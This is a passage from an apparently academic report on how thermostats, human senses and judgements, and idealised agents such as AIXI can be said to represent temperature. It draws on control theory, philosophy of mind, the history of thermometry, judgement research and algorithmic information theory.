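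Suppose McCarthy's thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree at each step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "OK" at 20 and "hot" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches the heating on at "cold" and off at "hot", and leaves it unchanged at "OK". If the room starts at 19 with the heating on, it warms to 21, the heating goes off, and the room cools to 19, when the heating comes on again. The set K consists of the four pairs in this cycle: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. The observer can therefore attribute to the thermostat the belief "19 or 20 degrees" when the heating is on and "20 or 21 degrees" when it is off.

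| Heating | Belief before | Possible after one step | Reading | What the reading leaves | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | OK | 20 | 19 or 20 (stays on) |
| On | 19 or 20 | 20 or 21 | Hot | 21 | 20 or 21 (goes off) |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | OK | 20 | 20 or 21 (stays off) |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or 20 | Cold | 19 | 19 or 20 (comes on) |

In every row, the new belief includes every possibility the reading leaves open, so the interpretation is consistent. A perfect reasoner would know the exact temperature after each reading, but the thermostat always loses some information because it has only two states in which to store it.

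The general theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with goal G and set K, if and only if, under this interpretation, its beliefs update consistently, they always imply that the goal is satisfied, and its belief is non-empty in at least one state. The proof is short because the beliefs and K contain the same information. K lists the pairs, and the beliefs group them by the agent's state.

The interpretation even allows for error, because the observer may attribute false beliefs about its surroundings to the agent. Suppose a child with a candle keeps the sensor reading "hot". The heating goes off and stays off, and the observer continues to attribute the belief "20 or 21 degrees" after the room has cooled to 19 and below, when the belief is false. Someone who reasoned from the original belief would notice the problem, because a room that was at 20 or 21 degrees and has cooled by one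 degree cannot produce the reading "hot". The thermostat only leaves the heating off. The definition does not specify what an agent should do after a reading that its beliefs make impossible.

The theorem gives the liberal view a precise version of Dennett's claim that the interpretation is possible only because of a real pattern in how the thermostat and the room affect each other. Attaching the thermostat to the wrong valve would destroy that pattern. The theorem also greatly weakens van Gelder's deepest argument, because the beliefs come directly from the mutual influence that he thought incompatible with representation. Virgo and colleagues proved the theorem only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so it does not strictly apply to Watt's governor, but the idea does not depend on keeping the agent and its environment separate.

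Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the observer still has a great deal of freedom, since somebody has to decide which part of the world is the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it. In the thermostat example, an observer who widened the goal to between 18 and 22 degrees could use a larger K. The belief would then be "between 18 and 21 degrees" with the heating on and "between 19 and 22" with it off. The thermostat's beliefs would be vaguer, although neither the thermostat nor the room had changed.

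A system also needs very little to have these beliefs. A doorstop has only one state and achieves its goal by staying where it is, so by the theorem it has an unchanging belief about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues, talks to witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs change with everything he learns. They leave it to future work to measure how far a system is from the doorstop.

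The definition also requires only that success be possible from some starting point. Because G can contain pairs of agent and environment states, an observer could define the door alarm's goal as ringing exactly when someone is in the greenhouse. The alarm then counts as a good regulator if there is even one possible course of events in which nobody ever comes through the window and nothing disturbs the door. An alarm with a dead battery also counts, as long as the greenhouse could stay empty forever.

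For these reasons, the theorem cannot show that thermostats have beliefs in a sense that Searle or Ramsey would reject. It restates a system's success as a set of beliefs, so those beliefs cannot explain the success. The theorem is more useful for comparing systems. The belief attributed to the doorstop never changes, while the one attributed to the thermostat switches between two values as the room's temperature changes. Someone who knows the thermostat's switching rule can predict what it will do next without attributing even those two beliefs to it. Nobody has a comparable rule for the detective, so anyone predicting which witness he will visit tomorrow has to consider what he believes.

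## Human senses and judgements

Armstrong gave the human in his comparison two internal variables for temperature, a feeling of heat and a careful estimate. He thought the feeling was a much worse guide. Studies of the skin help explain why, and studies of judgement show how much people can improve on the feeling.

### Warm and cold receptors

People sense heat and cold through nerve endings in the skin. These respond to the temperature of the skin, so the air in a room affects them only by warming or cooling the skin. Campillos, Ezquerra-Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Our Own Temperature Scale(s)*, explain that signals for warmth and cold start in different receptors, travel separately up the spinal cord and arrive in different parts of the brain. The receptors for harmless cold work between about 17 and 30°C, and those for harmless heat between about 36 and 43°C. Each type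 of receptor covers only part of one of these ranges, and its response isn't proportional to the temperature. A receptor that responds most strongly in the middle of its range can be equally active at a lower temperature and a higher one, so its activity alone isn't enough to work out how warm the skin is.

The receptors also respond to changes in temperature. According to Battistel, Vilardi and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation on humans' sensitivity to environmental temperature*, cold receptors suddenly fire faster when a person's surroundings begin to cool, and they keep responding once the surroundings are cold. A burst of activity might therefore come from skin that is cold or skin that is cooling quickly. Sensitivity also varies across the body, with the head more sensitive to warmth and the torso to cold. Battistel and colleagues cite measurements in which a device cooled or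 warmed a patch of skin by one degree a second. People noticed cooling after 1.48 degrees on the forearm and 2.02 degrees on the palm. They noticed warming after 2.61 degrees on the forearm and 2.65 degrees on the palm.

People judge temperature differences much better with their whole bodies. Battistel and colleagues asked 26 people to walk between four climate chambers, at temperatures between 23 and 25 degrees, and to say after each move whether the new chamber was warmer or colder. Across 3,120 judgements, people were right 75% of the time when the difference was 0.38 degrees, and 95% of the time when it was 0.92 degrees. Participants performed similarly, whether or not they said they felt the cold easily. Battistel and colleagues suggest that sudden changes are easier to detect than gradual ones, and that the brain may combine signals from a large area of skin.

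If the new chamber is equally likely to be warmer or colder, and people make both mistakes equally often, a judgement that is right 95% of the time carries 0.71 bits about which chamber is warmer, and one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits. This is better than Armstrong's low ranking of the feeling might suggest, but the judgement is about a different external quantity, the change in temperature between two chambers that a person visits within seconds of each other. Receptors that respond strongly to change are well suited to detecting this, but a person can't work out the temperature of either chamber from the feeling that one is warmer.

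### One bowl and two feelings

In 1690, John Locke described how the same water can feel both warm and cool. Someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold water for a minute or so, then puts both into a bowl of lukewarm water. The lukewarm water feels cool to the hand from the hot water and warm to the other. If each feeling stood for the temperature of the lukewarm water, at least one would be wrong, and the person couldn't tell which from the feelings alone. The sense of heat has little of the constancy that lets people see coal as black in any light.

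Materials produce a similar effect. In a room at 20 degrees, a steel rail feels much colder than a wooden one, though a thermometer left on each would show the same temperature. When skin at 33 degrees touches the steel, its surface drops almost at once to about 21 degrees, because steel quickly conducts heat away. Against the wood, it drops only to about 30.

In *Of sensory systems and the "aboutness" of mental states*, the philosopher Kathleen Akins (1996) used facts of this kind to argue against a common assumption about the senses. Most theories of content, including those that start from indication or correlation, treat a sense as something like a measuring instrument, which responds in the same way whenever an external quantity has a given value. Akins called the senses "narcissistic" because their signals depend on the organism's interests as well as on what is out there. The skin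 is a poor thermometer, since it responds differently to the same temperature in different places and similarly to different temperatures. But its uneven sensitivity and strong responses to change help an animal pull away before its skin burns and find shelter before it loses too much heat, and the animal rarely needs to know the temperature in degrees. Akins concluded that identifying receptors that detect objective properties is not enough to explain how people think about those properties.

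One reply is that the receptors track the flow of heat rather than temperature. The philosopher Richard Gray has proposed that feelings of heat and cold represent heat moving into or out of the body. On this view, the feelings from both hands in the lukewarm bowl are accurate, since one hand is losing heat to the water and the other is gaining heat from it. The steel rail also draws heat from the skin faster than the wooden one, so the difference in how they feel is accurate too. The feelings can still be wrong, as when menthol makes the skin feel cool though it is losing no extra heat.

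Heat flow fits the bowls and the rails very well, but everyday comfort less well. A person resting in a comfortable room gives off roughly 100 watts and does not feel cold. A swimmer in a cool pool feels cold at first and much less cold after a few minutes, though the water is still drawing heat away. So a person can feel neutral while losing heat, and the same flow can feel different at different times. A defender of the proposal could measure the flow relative to what the skin has become used to, but that quantity depends on the body's recent history, as Akins said it would.

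A follower of Millikan could say instead that the feeling represents whatever must be true for people's responses to it to succeed. Putting on a coat has helped people who were losing too much heat, so feeling cold would represent a need to keep heat in. Battistel and colleagues describe an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that supports something like this for pleasantness. People who came from a room at 30 degrees found 20 degrees pleasant, but people who had been at 20 degrees preferred 30. Yet someone who comes indoors on a hot day finds the room both cool and pleasant, and later, when they no longer need to lose heat, it may still feel cool but not pleasant. Bodily need therefore seems to explain the pleasantness better than the coolness.

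Neither reply shows that the feeling of heat represents the temperature of things, so Akins's argument is convincing on that point. It is less convincing as a reason to doubt that the feeling is about anything, because the feeling could represent heat flow, which is as objective as temperature.

### Whether a sense can always be wrong

When the feeling doesn't match temperature, these replies all identify a quantity that it does match and treat that as the content. Angela Mendelovici objects that this makes it very hard for a sense to be wrong all the time. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), she borrows a distinction from statistics. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A school examination might be reliable and still be a poor predictor of success at university.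 Similarly, she says, a state reliably misrepresents a property if it presents objects as having that property, most or all of them don't have it, and the same mistake recurs in the same kinds of circumstances.

Her own examples are colour and taste. Applied to heat, the idea would be that feeling warmth represents the water as having a simple quality of hotness, exactly as it feels, when the water contains only moving molecules. Every feeling of warmth would then be mistaken. It would still be useful, because scalding water would consistently produce the same mistaken feeling, and people could learn to avoid the water when they feel it.

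This usefulness causes trouble for function theories. If feeling warm helped people's ancestors by varying with heat flow, and a state represents whatever it usefully varied with, then the feeling represents heat flow and is usually right. A function theory can allow a reliable error if the world has changed since the state was selected. But as Mendelovici points out, such errors would tend to disappear, since later selection would favour the state for whatever it now tracks. Fodor's theory has a different difficulty, because it requires that heat flow would not cause the feeling unless hotness did. If nothing is hot in the required sense, heat flow causes the feeling even though hotness never actually does.

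Mendelovici claims that these theories exclude one kind of reliable error, which she calls clean cases, where the error is useful, stable and otherwise normal. In this paper she argues that a theory of content shouldn't rule out such cases in advance, but not that any exist. Artiga (2013) replied in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* that function theories can accommodate most cases and that failing to accommodate the rest is not objectionable. According to Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Artiga agrees that function theories exclude the clean cases and disputes only whether this matters.

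It matters if we can find out what a feeling represents other than by finding out what it tracks. The experiment with the bowls doesn't clearly provide a way to do this. People are surprised when their hands disagree, which suggests that they took both feelings to be about the water, since feelings about heat flow wouldn't conflict. But the surprise might instead come from a belief that people form based on the feelings, such as that the water is warm, and a tracking theorist can accept that this belief is false.

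Armstrong's definition avoids the dispute because it assigns no content beyond a match within E. Under it, the feeling would be a fairly good symbol for heat flow and a poor one for temperature, but the definition does not settle which of the two the feeling is wrong about.

### Thermometers before there was a standard

If the feeling of heat is such a poor guide to temperature, it is puzzling how people came to know that temperature existed. They had no better thermometer to check the first ones against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang traced how they managed and described a general difficulty with measuring a quantity that nobody can observe directly. People have to infer it from one they can observe, such as the height of a column of mercury, using a rule that connects the two. But testing the rule would require knowing the values of both quantities,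 including the one that nobody can yet measure.

In Chang's account, people first judged temperature by sensation. Early devices had no numbers and showed only whether something was getting hotter or colder. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with what the skin could detect, but later let them overrule the skin. In the case of the bowls, it is simpler to suppose that the lukewarm water has a single temperature, as the device shows, than that it is warm and cool at once, so it was reasonable to blame the hands.

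A thermometer's numbers required fixed points, such as freezing and boiling water, and these needed checking as well. Water does not always boil at the same temperature, even at the same air pressure. In a smooth vessel it can heat well past its usual boiling point, particularly without dissolved air. The temperature of the steam above it is steadier, and in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer there.

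Thermometers that agreed at two fixed points still disagreed between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are each marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, with equal divisions between, then when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26. At most one of them can be right. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to decide by mixing equal amounts of hot and cold water, assuming the mixture's temperature would be halfway between theirs. Mercury came closest to that value. But the assumption holds only if water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, and confirming that requires an accurate thermometer.

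In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that needed much weaker assumptions. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, two thermometers of that type must agree with each other. He found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so at least some of them were wrong. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when they contained air of different densities. This did not prove that they were right, since instruments can share an error.

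Armstrong wanted someone to define x first, without looking at X, and then check how well they match. The makers of thermometers instead adjusted their idea of temperature and their instruments together. Armstrong warned against adjusting x to improve a match, but the thermometer makers had to satisfy many constraints at once. A definition of temperature that suited one mercury thermometer would have been useless if it made other thermometers inconsistent or the laws of gases hopelessly complicated. In 1848, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature that did not depend on any particular substance.

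Human concepts helped to fix the quantity, because they determined what people set out to measure. In the 1910s, the physiologist Leonard Hill developed the kata thermometer, which the user warms and then leaves to cool. The time it takes to fall from about 38 to 35 °C shows how strongly the surroundings draw heat from a warm body. A draught shortens this time even if the air temperature stays the same, so the reading is closer to what the skin senses. People who cared only about comfort might have used the word "temperature" for this rate of heat loss. That choice would not have changed how fast the bulb cools, and they would eventually have needed ordinary temperature as well, to explain when ice melts.

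### Estimating degrees without a thermometer

A person without a thermometer can have a feeling of heat, an untrained guess at the temperature in degrees, or a guess improved by practice. Which of these counts as the person's internal representation of temperature depends on what the person uses it for. A feeling of heat is enough for deciding to take off a coat, but telling a friend what to pack requires an estimate in degrees.

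Campillos and colleagues compared people's sensations of temperature with their untrained guesses in degrees. Participants slid one finger along a metal bar that was cold at one end and hot at the other. They stopped wherever the sensation changed, for instance from "cold" to "neutral", and estimated the temperature there. For any given change, the standard deviation across people was 1.5 to 4 degrees for the actual temperature and 3.5 to 14 degrees for the estimate. People therefore agreed fairly well about where the sensation changed, but not about the temperature there in degrees. In the cold and neutral parts of the bar, the estimates were also too low on average. That may be partly because metal below skin temperature feels colder than air at the same temperature, so the result can't simply be extended to guesses of room temperature.

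There is some evidence of a similar gap for air. In Climate Foresight's *Yes. You can feel one degree*, Laura Battistel said that when she asked people in her climate chambers how large the temperature differences were, their average answer was five degrees, when the real difference was about one. This is an interview recollection, not a published measurement, but National Geographic's *Another summer of extreme heat is ahead* also reports that participants tended to overestimate. The participants could tell which room was warmer but misjudged by how much. Tracking theories can easily allow this reliable error, since "five degrees" gets its content from thermometers and not from the speaker's feeling.

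Air temperature is also only part of what makes people feel hot. Rohles (2009), drawing on nearly 40 years of research into thermal comfort, lists six variables: air temperature, humidity, heat radiating from the surroundings, air movement, physical activity and clothing. In *Variable and dynamic associations between hot weather, thermal comfort, and individuals' emotional states during summertime*, air temperature was the best predictor of how hot people found the weather, with a standardised coefficient of 0.25. The coefficients for sunshine and wind were 0.16 and 0.06, and humidity had no clear effect. Someone who guesses the air temperature from how hot they feel will therefore guess too high in sunshine unless they allow for the sun's effect.

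Some psychologists have claimed that people's thoughts affect their estimates of temperature. In *Maintaining Warm, Trusting Relationships with Brands*, IJzerman, Janssen and Coan (2015) reported five studies, with 2,552 participants in total, and found that people gave higher estimates after thinking positively about brands they saw as friendly. The wider claim is in dispute. After other researchers tried to replicate a related effect, IJzerman, Szymkow and Parzuchowski (2016) concluded in *Warmer hearts, and warmer, but noisier rooms* that the effect was probably real, but only in colder rooms. A restriction that researchers add after seeing the results, like a match that an analyst finds by searching, may be due to chance and needs a new test.

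### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed a way to study guesses like these that separates a person's mistakes from the difficulty of the task. Suppose someone looks out of a window each morning and guesses the outdoor temperature. They can't see the temperature, only cues such as frost, sunshine and the coats of passers-by. These cues are related to the true temperature in one way and to the person's guess in another. Brunswik compared the cues to a lens between the person and the world.

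The main score is achievement, which is the correlation between the person's judgements and the true values over a sample of situations. In this report's notation, the judgement is X, the true value is x and the sample comes from E. Researchers fit one linear formula that predicts x from the cues and another that predicts X from the same cues. Achievement is then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)].

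Rₑ measures how well the first formula predicts the true temperature, and so how predictable the temperature is from the cues. Rₛ measures how well the second formula predicts the person's guesses, and so how consistently they use the cues. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and is high if the person gives each cue about the right weight. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It can be positive if the person uses a cue that the researchers left out, or combines cues in a way that a linear formula misses. If C is zero, achievement is G·Rₑ·Rₛ, so it cannot exceed Rₑ even if the person uses the cues perfectly.

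In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) combined the results of 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks. The tasks covered a wide range of subjects, so the results concern human judgement in general and not temperature in particular. In the earlier version, mean achievement was 0.55. The means for G, Rₑ and Rₛ were similar, at 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80. The weights, the cues and inconsistency each caused a moderate loss, and these losses multiplied together. If judgements and true values both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 0.26 bits of information.

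Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts did not achieve more than novices overall, though they applied their own rules more consistently once task difficulty was taken into account. Achievement was lower with more than three cues (0.51) than with two (0.63). Replacing each person with a linear formula fitted to their own judgements would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64, because a formula is applied the same way every time. In the 163 tasks with scores from before and after learning, achievement rose by an average of 0.18, or 44% of the starting level. The most useful feedback was information about how the cues relate to the true value, and there was no evidence that hearing the right answer after each guess helped. If this applies to temperature, someone learning to estimate it should learn how much difference wind and sunshine make, as well as checking a thermometer.

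*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies and 1,151 people, criticises earlier reviews for not correcting for problems such as measurement error. Random measurement error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, so the average of 0.55 may be too low.

Achievement also depends heavily on E. Suppose a person's guesses of the temperature are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Their achievement is 0.94 over a year in which the true temperature has a standard deviation of 8 degrees, but 0.55 over a month in which the standard deviation is 2 degrees, even though the person is equally skilled in both. Brunswik therefore wanted researchers to sample situations as people normally meet them, much as Quigley and Maynard want auditors to declare a reference distribution.

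The climate chambers illustrate another limitation of correlation. Someone who multiplies every temperature difference by five can have an achievement of 1, and so can someone whose guesses are always ten degrees too high. Guesses that are reliable in Mendelovici's sense can score highly even when every one is wrong.

Weather forecasters show how well people can do on a favourable task. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, 1997) analysed human forecasts of temperature and precipitation. Unlike experts in many other studies, the forecasters were highly accurate and largely agreed with one another. They did better than an operational forecasting model and about as well as a linear regression. The regression's similar accuracy suggests that much of their success came from having excellent cues. A forecaster who could only look out of the window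 would have the same training but a much lower Rₑ.

### What people add to their senses

A thermometer improves G, Rₑ and Rₛ in the lens model. Suppose the person at the window has a G of 0.95, an Rₑ of 0.80 and an Rₛ of 0.80, and C is zero, so their achievement is 0.61. If they hang a good thermometer outside and rely on it, all three terms might rise to 0.99, which would raise their achievement to 0.97. The thermometer predicts the temperature better than frost or coats do, and reading it leaves little room for inconsistency or for misjudging the weight of each cue.

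This applies only while the thermometer works, and reasoning helps when it doesn't. If a second thermometer gives a different reading, a person knows, as Regnault did, that at least one is wrong, even if they don't yet know the true temperature. They can then look for a cause and test it, for instance by moving one thermometer out of the sun.

Other people can also help, because averaging several people's guesses reduces errors that are independent of one another. If 16 people's guesses have a standard deviation of 8 degrees and their errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the average is only 2 degrees. Averaging does not reduce a shared error, such as the low guesses in the experiment with the metal bar. Removing a shared error requires a common standard, which people created for temperature by finding fixed points and comparing instruments. Without that standard, a person could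 still feel that one room was warmer than another, but could not think that a room was 21 degrees.

Relying on others in this way makes people's estimates vulnerable to lies and bad instruments. A person's thoughts about degrees also get part of their content from other people. This dependence differs from that of the number on a thermostat's dial, whose content is derived, because a person who doubts a thermometer can test it in melting ice, while the dial plays no part in choosing or checking the standard behind its numbers.

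## Idealised agents

People can try only a few explanations of a strange reading before they have to act. Two different idealised agents do not have this limit. Armstrong's superintelligent robot is a program that a computer could run. Armstrong stipulated that it was extremely capable and highly motivated to record the correct temperature, but he did not say how it worked. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, has an exact formula that no computer could ever carry out in full. It acts to maximise reward, so it has no reason to find out the temperature unless its reward depends on it.

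### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI takes an action a and receives an input y, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Its history h is the list of all its actions and inputs so far. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its inputs and gives shorter programs more weight. In the version that Ring and Orseau set out in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the total weight behind a history is

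ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|),

where the sum runs over every program q that would have produced the inputs in h in response to the actions in h, and |q| is the program's length in bits. The probability of the next input is the share of this weight that belongs to programs predicting it:

ξ(y|h,a) = ξ(hay) / ξ(h).

AIXI then works out the value of each possible action:

V(h,a) = Σ ξ(y|h,a) · [r + max V(hay,a′)].

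The sum is over all possible inputs y, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the calculation stops a fixed number of steps into the future. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so it plans on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose AIXI controls the heating in a room. Its readings so far fit both a program in which the heating warms the room and one in which the heating warms it until a certain date and cools it afterwards. The second program is longer because it has to specify the date. If this takes 20 extra bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the weight of the first.

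*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the theory of AIXI, assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. It acknowledges that AIXI's major drawback is that it is incomputable. Anyone who wants to build something like AIXI has to settle for an approximation.

### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

Armstrong used the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no computable agent can match x everywhere. He concluded that the greenhouse robot, because it is computable, must be wrong in some absurdly complicated cases where the other four watchers are right.

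The general lesson of these theorems is that every learning method relies on assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. As Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction*, a precise result has to specify the learning problem and a standard of success, and a free lunch may exist if that standard is weak enough. The best-known results give equal weight to all possibilities. If every sequence of occupied and empty nights is equally likely, any rule for predicting the next night from previous ones is right half the time. This is true of uncomputable rules as well, so it does not support Armstrong's reasoning from computability. It would also make the robot no better than the door alarm, the opposite of what he wanted to say.

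A different argument does depend on computability. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. One can compute this sequence by running the predictor and making each term the opposite of what it predicts. In the greenhouse, this would require a machine that runs a copy of the robot's program and sends someone inside on exactly the nights when the copy predicts that nobody will come. The program for this sequence is only slightly longer than the robot's program, so the environment need not be much more complicated than the robot.

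Legg's result is about predicting what comes next, whereas the watchers have to say whether someone is in the greenhouse now. If the robot looks inside after the machine has sent someone in, it will see them. The environment can keep the robot wrong about the present only if it also controls what reaches the robot's sensors.

Once the environment can do that, a much simpler argument is available. Two environments could give the robot exactly the same inputs even though the greenhouse is occupied in one and empty in the other. The robot must be wrong in at least one of them, and so must any other agent in its position, including AIXI. The argument also covers the cases Armstrong described, since somebody could forge every signal that reaches the robot, including its view of the other watchers, while a burglar walks through the door in front of the camera and the guard. Armstrong's conclusion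 is correct, but it holds because different worlds can give an agent the same inputs, not because the robot is computable.

Computability limits how well an agent can predict. Sterkenburg describes a predictor that takes a weighted average over all computable probability rules, each with some positive weight. If one of those rules governs the environment, the average's predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. Not knowing the rule in advance also adds only a limited amount of total surprise, measured as before by −log₂ of the probability given to what happened. If a rule started with a weight of 1/1,024, the average's total surprise never exceeds that rule's by more than 10 bits, however long the sequence. But the average is not computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, by an argument like Legg's, that no computable method can detect every computable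 pattern. AIXI uses a closely related average, so it can be general in a way that the robot cannot.

Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. No short program could therefore make the door alarm a universal predictor. However, even a simple predictor can succeed in some very complicated environments. One that always predicts an empty greenhouse will eventually be right about any sequence in which visitors stop coming, however complicated the earlier pattern of visits was.

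### Giving more weight to simple environments

Armstrong wagered that the total probability of the environments where a watcher does well rises from the door alarm to the robot. To turn this into a number, let Kᵢ be the length in bits of the shortest program for environment i, and let mᵢ be 1 if X matches x well there and 0 if it does not. The score is

S(X) = Σ mᵢ · 2^(−Kᵢ) / Σ 2^(−Kᵢ).

The length of the shortest program depends on the universal machine, which is in effect the programming language. The table shows an invented example with four environments and two machines. In the last environment, someone forges the robot's inputs but not the thermostat's or the human's.

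| Environment | Bits, machine 1 | Bits, machine 2 | Thermostat | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | 2 | 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| Sun on the thermometer | 3 | 6 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Clever adversary | 4 | 7 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Forged inputs for the robot | 6 | 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| **Score on machine 1** | | | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| **Score on machine 2** | | | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

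The first machine gives Armstrong's ordering, and the second puts the robot last. Changing machines changes the length of a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If that number is 100, a weight can change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run. It changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by only a constant, because the evidence gradually outweighs the initial weights. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this is not true for agents that act. They examine the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure, which is the score above with an agent's expected reward in place of mᵢ. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the weights come from the same machine AIXI uses. With other weights, AIXI can score almost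 0 while other agents score almost 1. Any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, gets close to the highest possible score for some choice of machine.

One construction can make AIXI imitate a thermostat. It gives most of the weight to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent switches the heating as a thermostat would, but that never gives reward again after the first departure from that rule. While AIXI follows the rule, nothing it observes counts against this environment, so the environment's weight never falls. AIXI will keep following the rule as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. It may then predict its readings very well, but it will never move the thermometer out of the sun to see how they change.

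Armstrong's wager relied on updating the weights and on choosing a sensible language. Updating removes environments that conflict with the evidence, but not one in which the forgery begins tomorrow. It is reasonable to ask for a sensible language, since the second machine in the table is clearly contrived, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a natural universal machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. That still requires choosing a reference machine. It also doesn't exclude much, because Leike and Hutter's contrived machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs when ε is 0.001.

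An ordering would hold on every machine if each watcher were right wherever the one below it was right, but Armstrong's examples show that a watcher can be wrong where the one below it is right. Leike and Hutter prove a similar result for reward. No way of behaving earns at least as much reward as another in every computable environment and more in some, because if two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the other's. The robot can therefore rank above the thermostat only under some choice of weights.

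Practical decisions are better made by weighting environments by how often they occur. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a lot of knowledge about our environment do better on Earth than AIXI does. A purpose-built driving system would be a better choice than AIXI for driving a car, although it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Similarly, a greenhouse owner who knows how common burglars and bears are in the area has much better weights than any universal machine can supply.

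### AIXI's missing temperature variable

Applying Armstrong's definition to AIXI requires an internal variable X for the temperature, but AIXI has no obvious candidate. Its hypotheses are programs that produce inputs, and a program need not contain a quantity labelled "temperature". Suppose AIXI receives readings from a thermometer. One program might store a single number for the room's warmth and update it when the heating comes on. Another might simulate every molecule of the air. A third might compute the next reading directly from past readings and actions. If the three programs produce the same readings, AIXI does not need to choose between them.

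The reading AIXI expects next is an obvious candidate for X, because AIXI assigns a probability to each possible reading. But the reading is a near cause of what AIXI does, like the current in the thermostat's wire. When the sun shines on the thermometer, AIXI can predict the high reading perfectly without containing anything that stands for the cooler room.

Someone could get around this by deciding which part of each program corresponds to the room, reading the temperature from that part and averaging the results by weight. AIXI's formula never calculates this average. It might be an excellent estimate, but the person would have supplied the connection between the programs and the room, much as Armstrong's superintelligence supplied the accurate estimate it worked out from a person's senses.

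One could reply that AIXI would behave as if it had a temperature variable whenever doing so brought more reward. If a separate, accurate sensor determined its reward, AIXI could learn to discount the high reading on sunny mornings, and the programs with the most weight would probably treat the sun and the heating separately. This makes it plausible that the programs contain something that tracks temperature, but they may not all contain it in the same place or in a form that a person could recognise.

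### Carrying a quantity from one model to another

The same problem arises for an agent that starts with a clearly labelled temperature and later replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the goal would no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of what exists.

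De Blanc translates each state of the new model into states of the old one, then applies the old goal to the translation. The translation is probabilistic because a new state may correspond partly to several old ones. A second translation runs in the opposite direction. He chooses the pair so that translating a state from either model into the other, working out the effect of an action there and translating back gives a result as close as possible to what the original model predicts. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match as closely as possible.

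De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searched for translations from random starting points. In the best of 10 runs, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The new middle location corresponded about equally to the two old inner locations.

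The result depends on the agent's goal. If the agent had wanted to stand at the second location from the left, the same translation would give the new second location a value of 1 and the new middle location a value of about 0.5. It is unclear whether the middle location deserves half the credit or the old goal did not cover this case. Armstrong's question about whether a machine can be "good" is similar, because it also requires extending a concept beyond the environments where it was well defined.

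Temperature is more like the end of the corridor than the middle. Kelvin's definition does not refer to atoms, and any later physics has to reproduce what heat engines do. An agent that defined temperature by its relations to heat and work would have much less trouble with quantum physics than one that defined it by the motion of atoms. De Blanc's method uses relations of this kind, since it depends only on how states respond to actions and affect the sensors, not on their labels. He acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite-state models and would take too much computation for large ones.

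AIXI never faces an ontological crisis, because its goal refers only to its reward and its possible inputs stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory, because people build agents to change the world and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes.

### An agent outside its world

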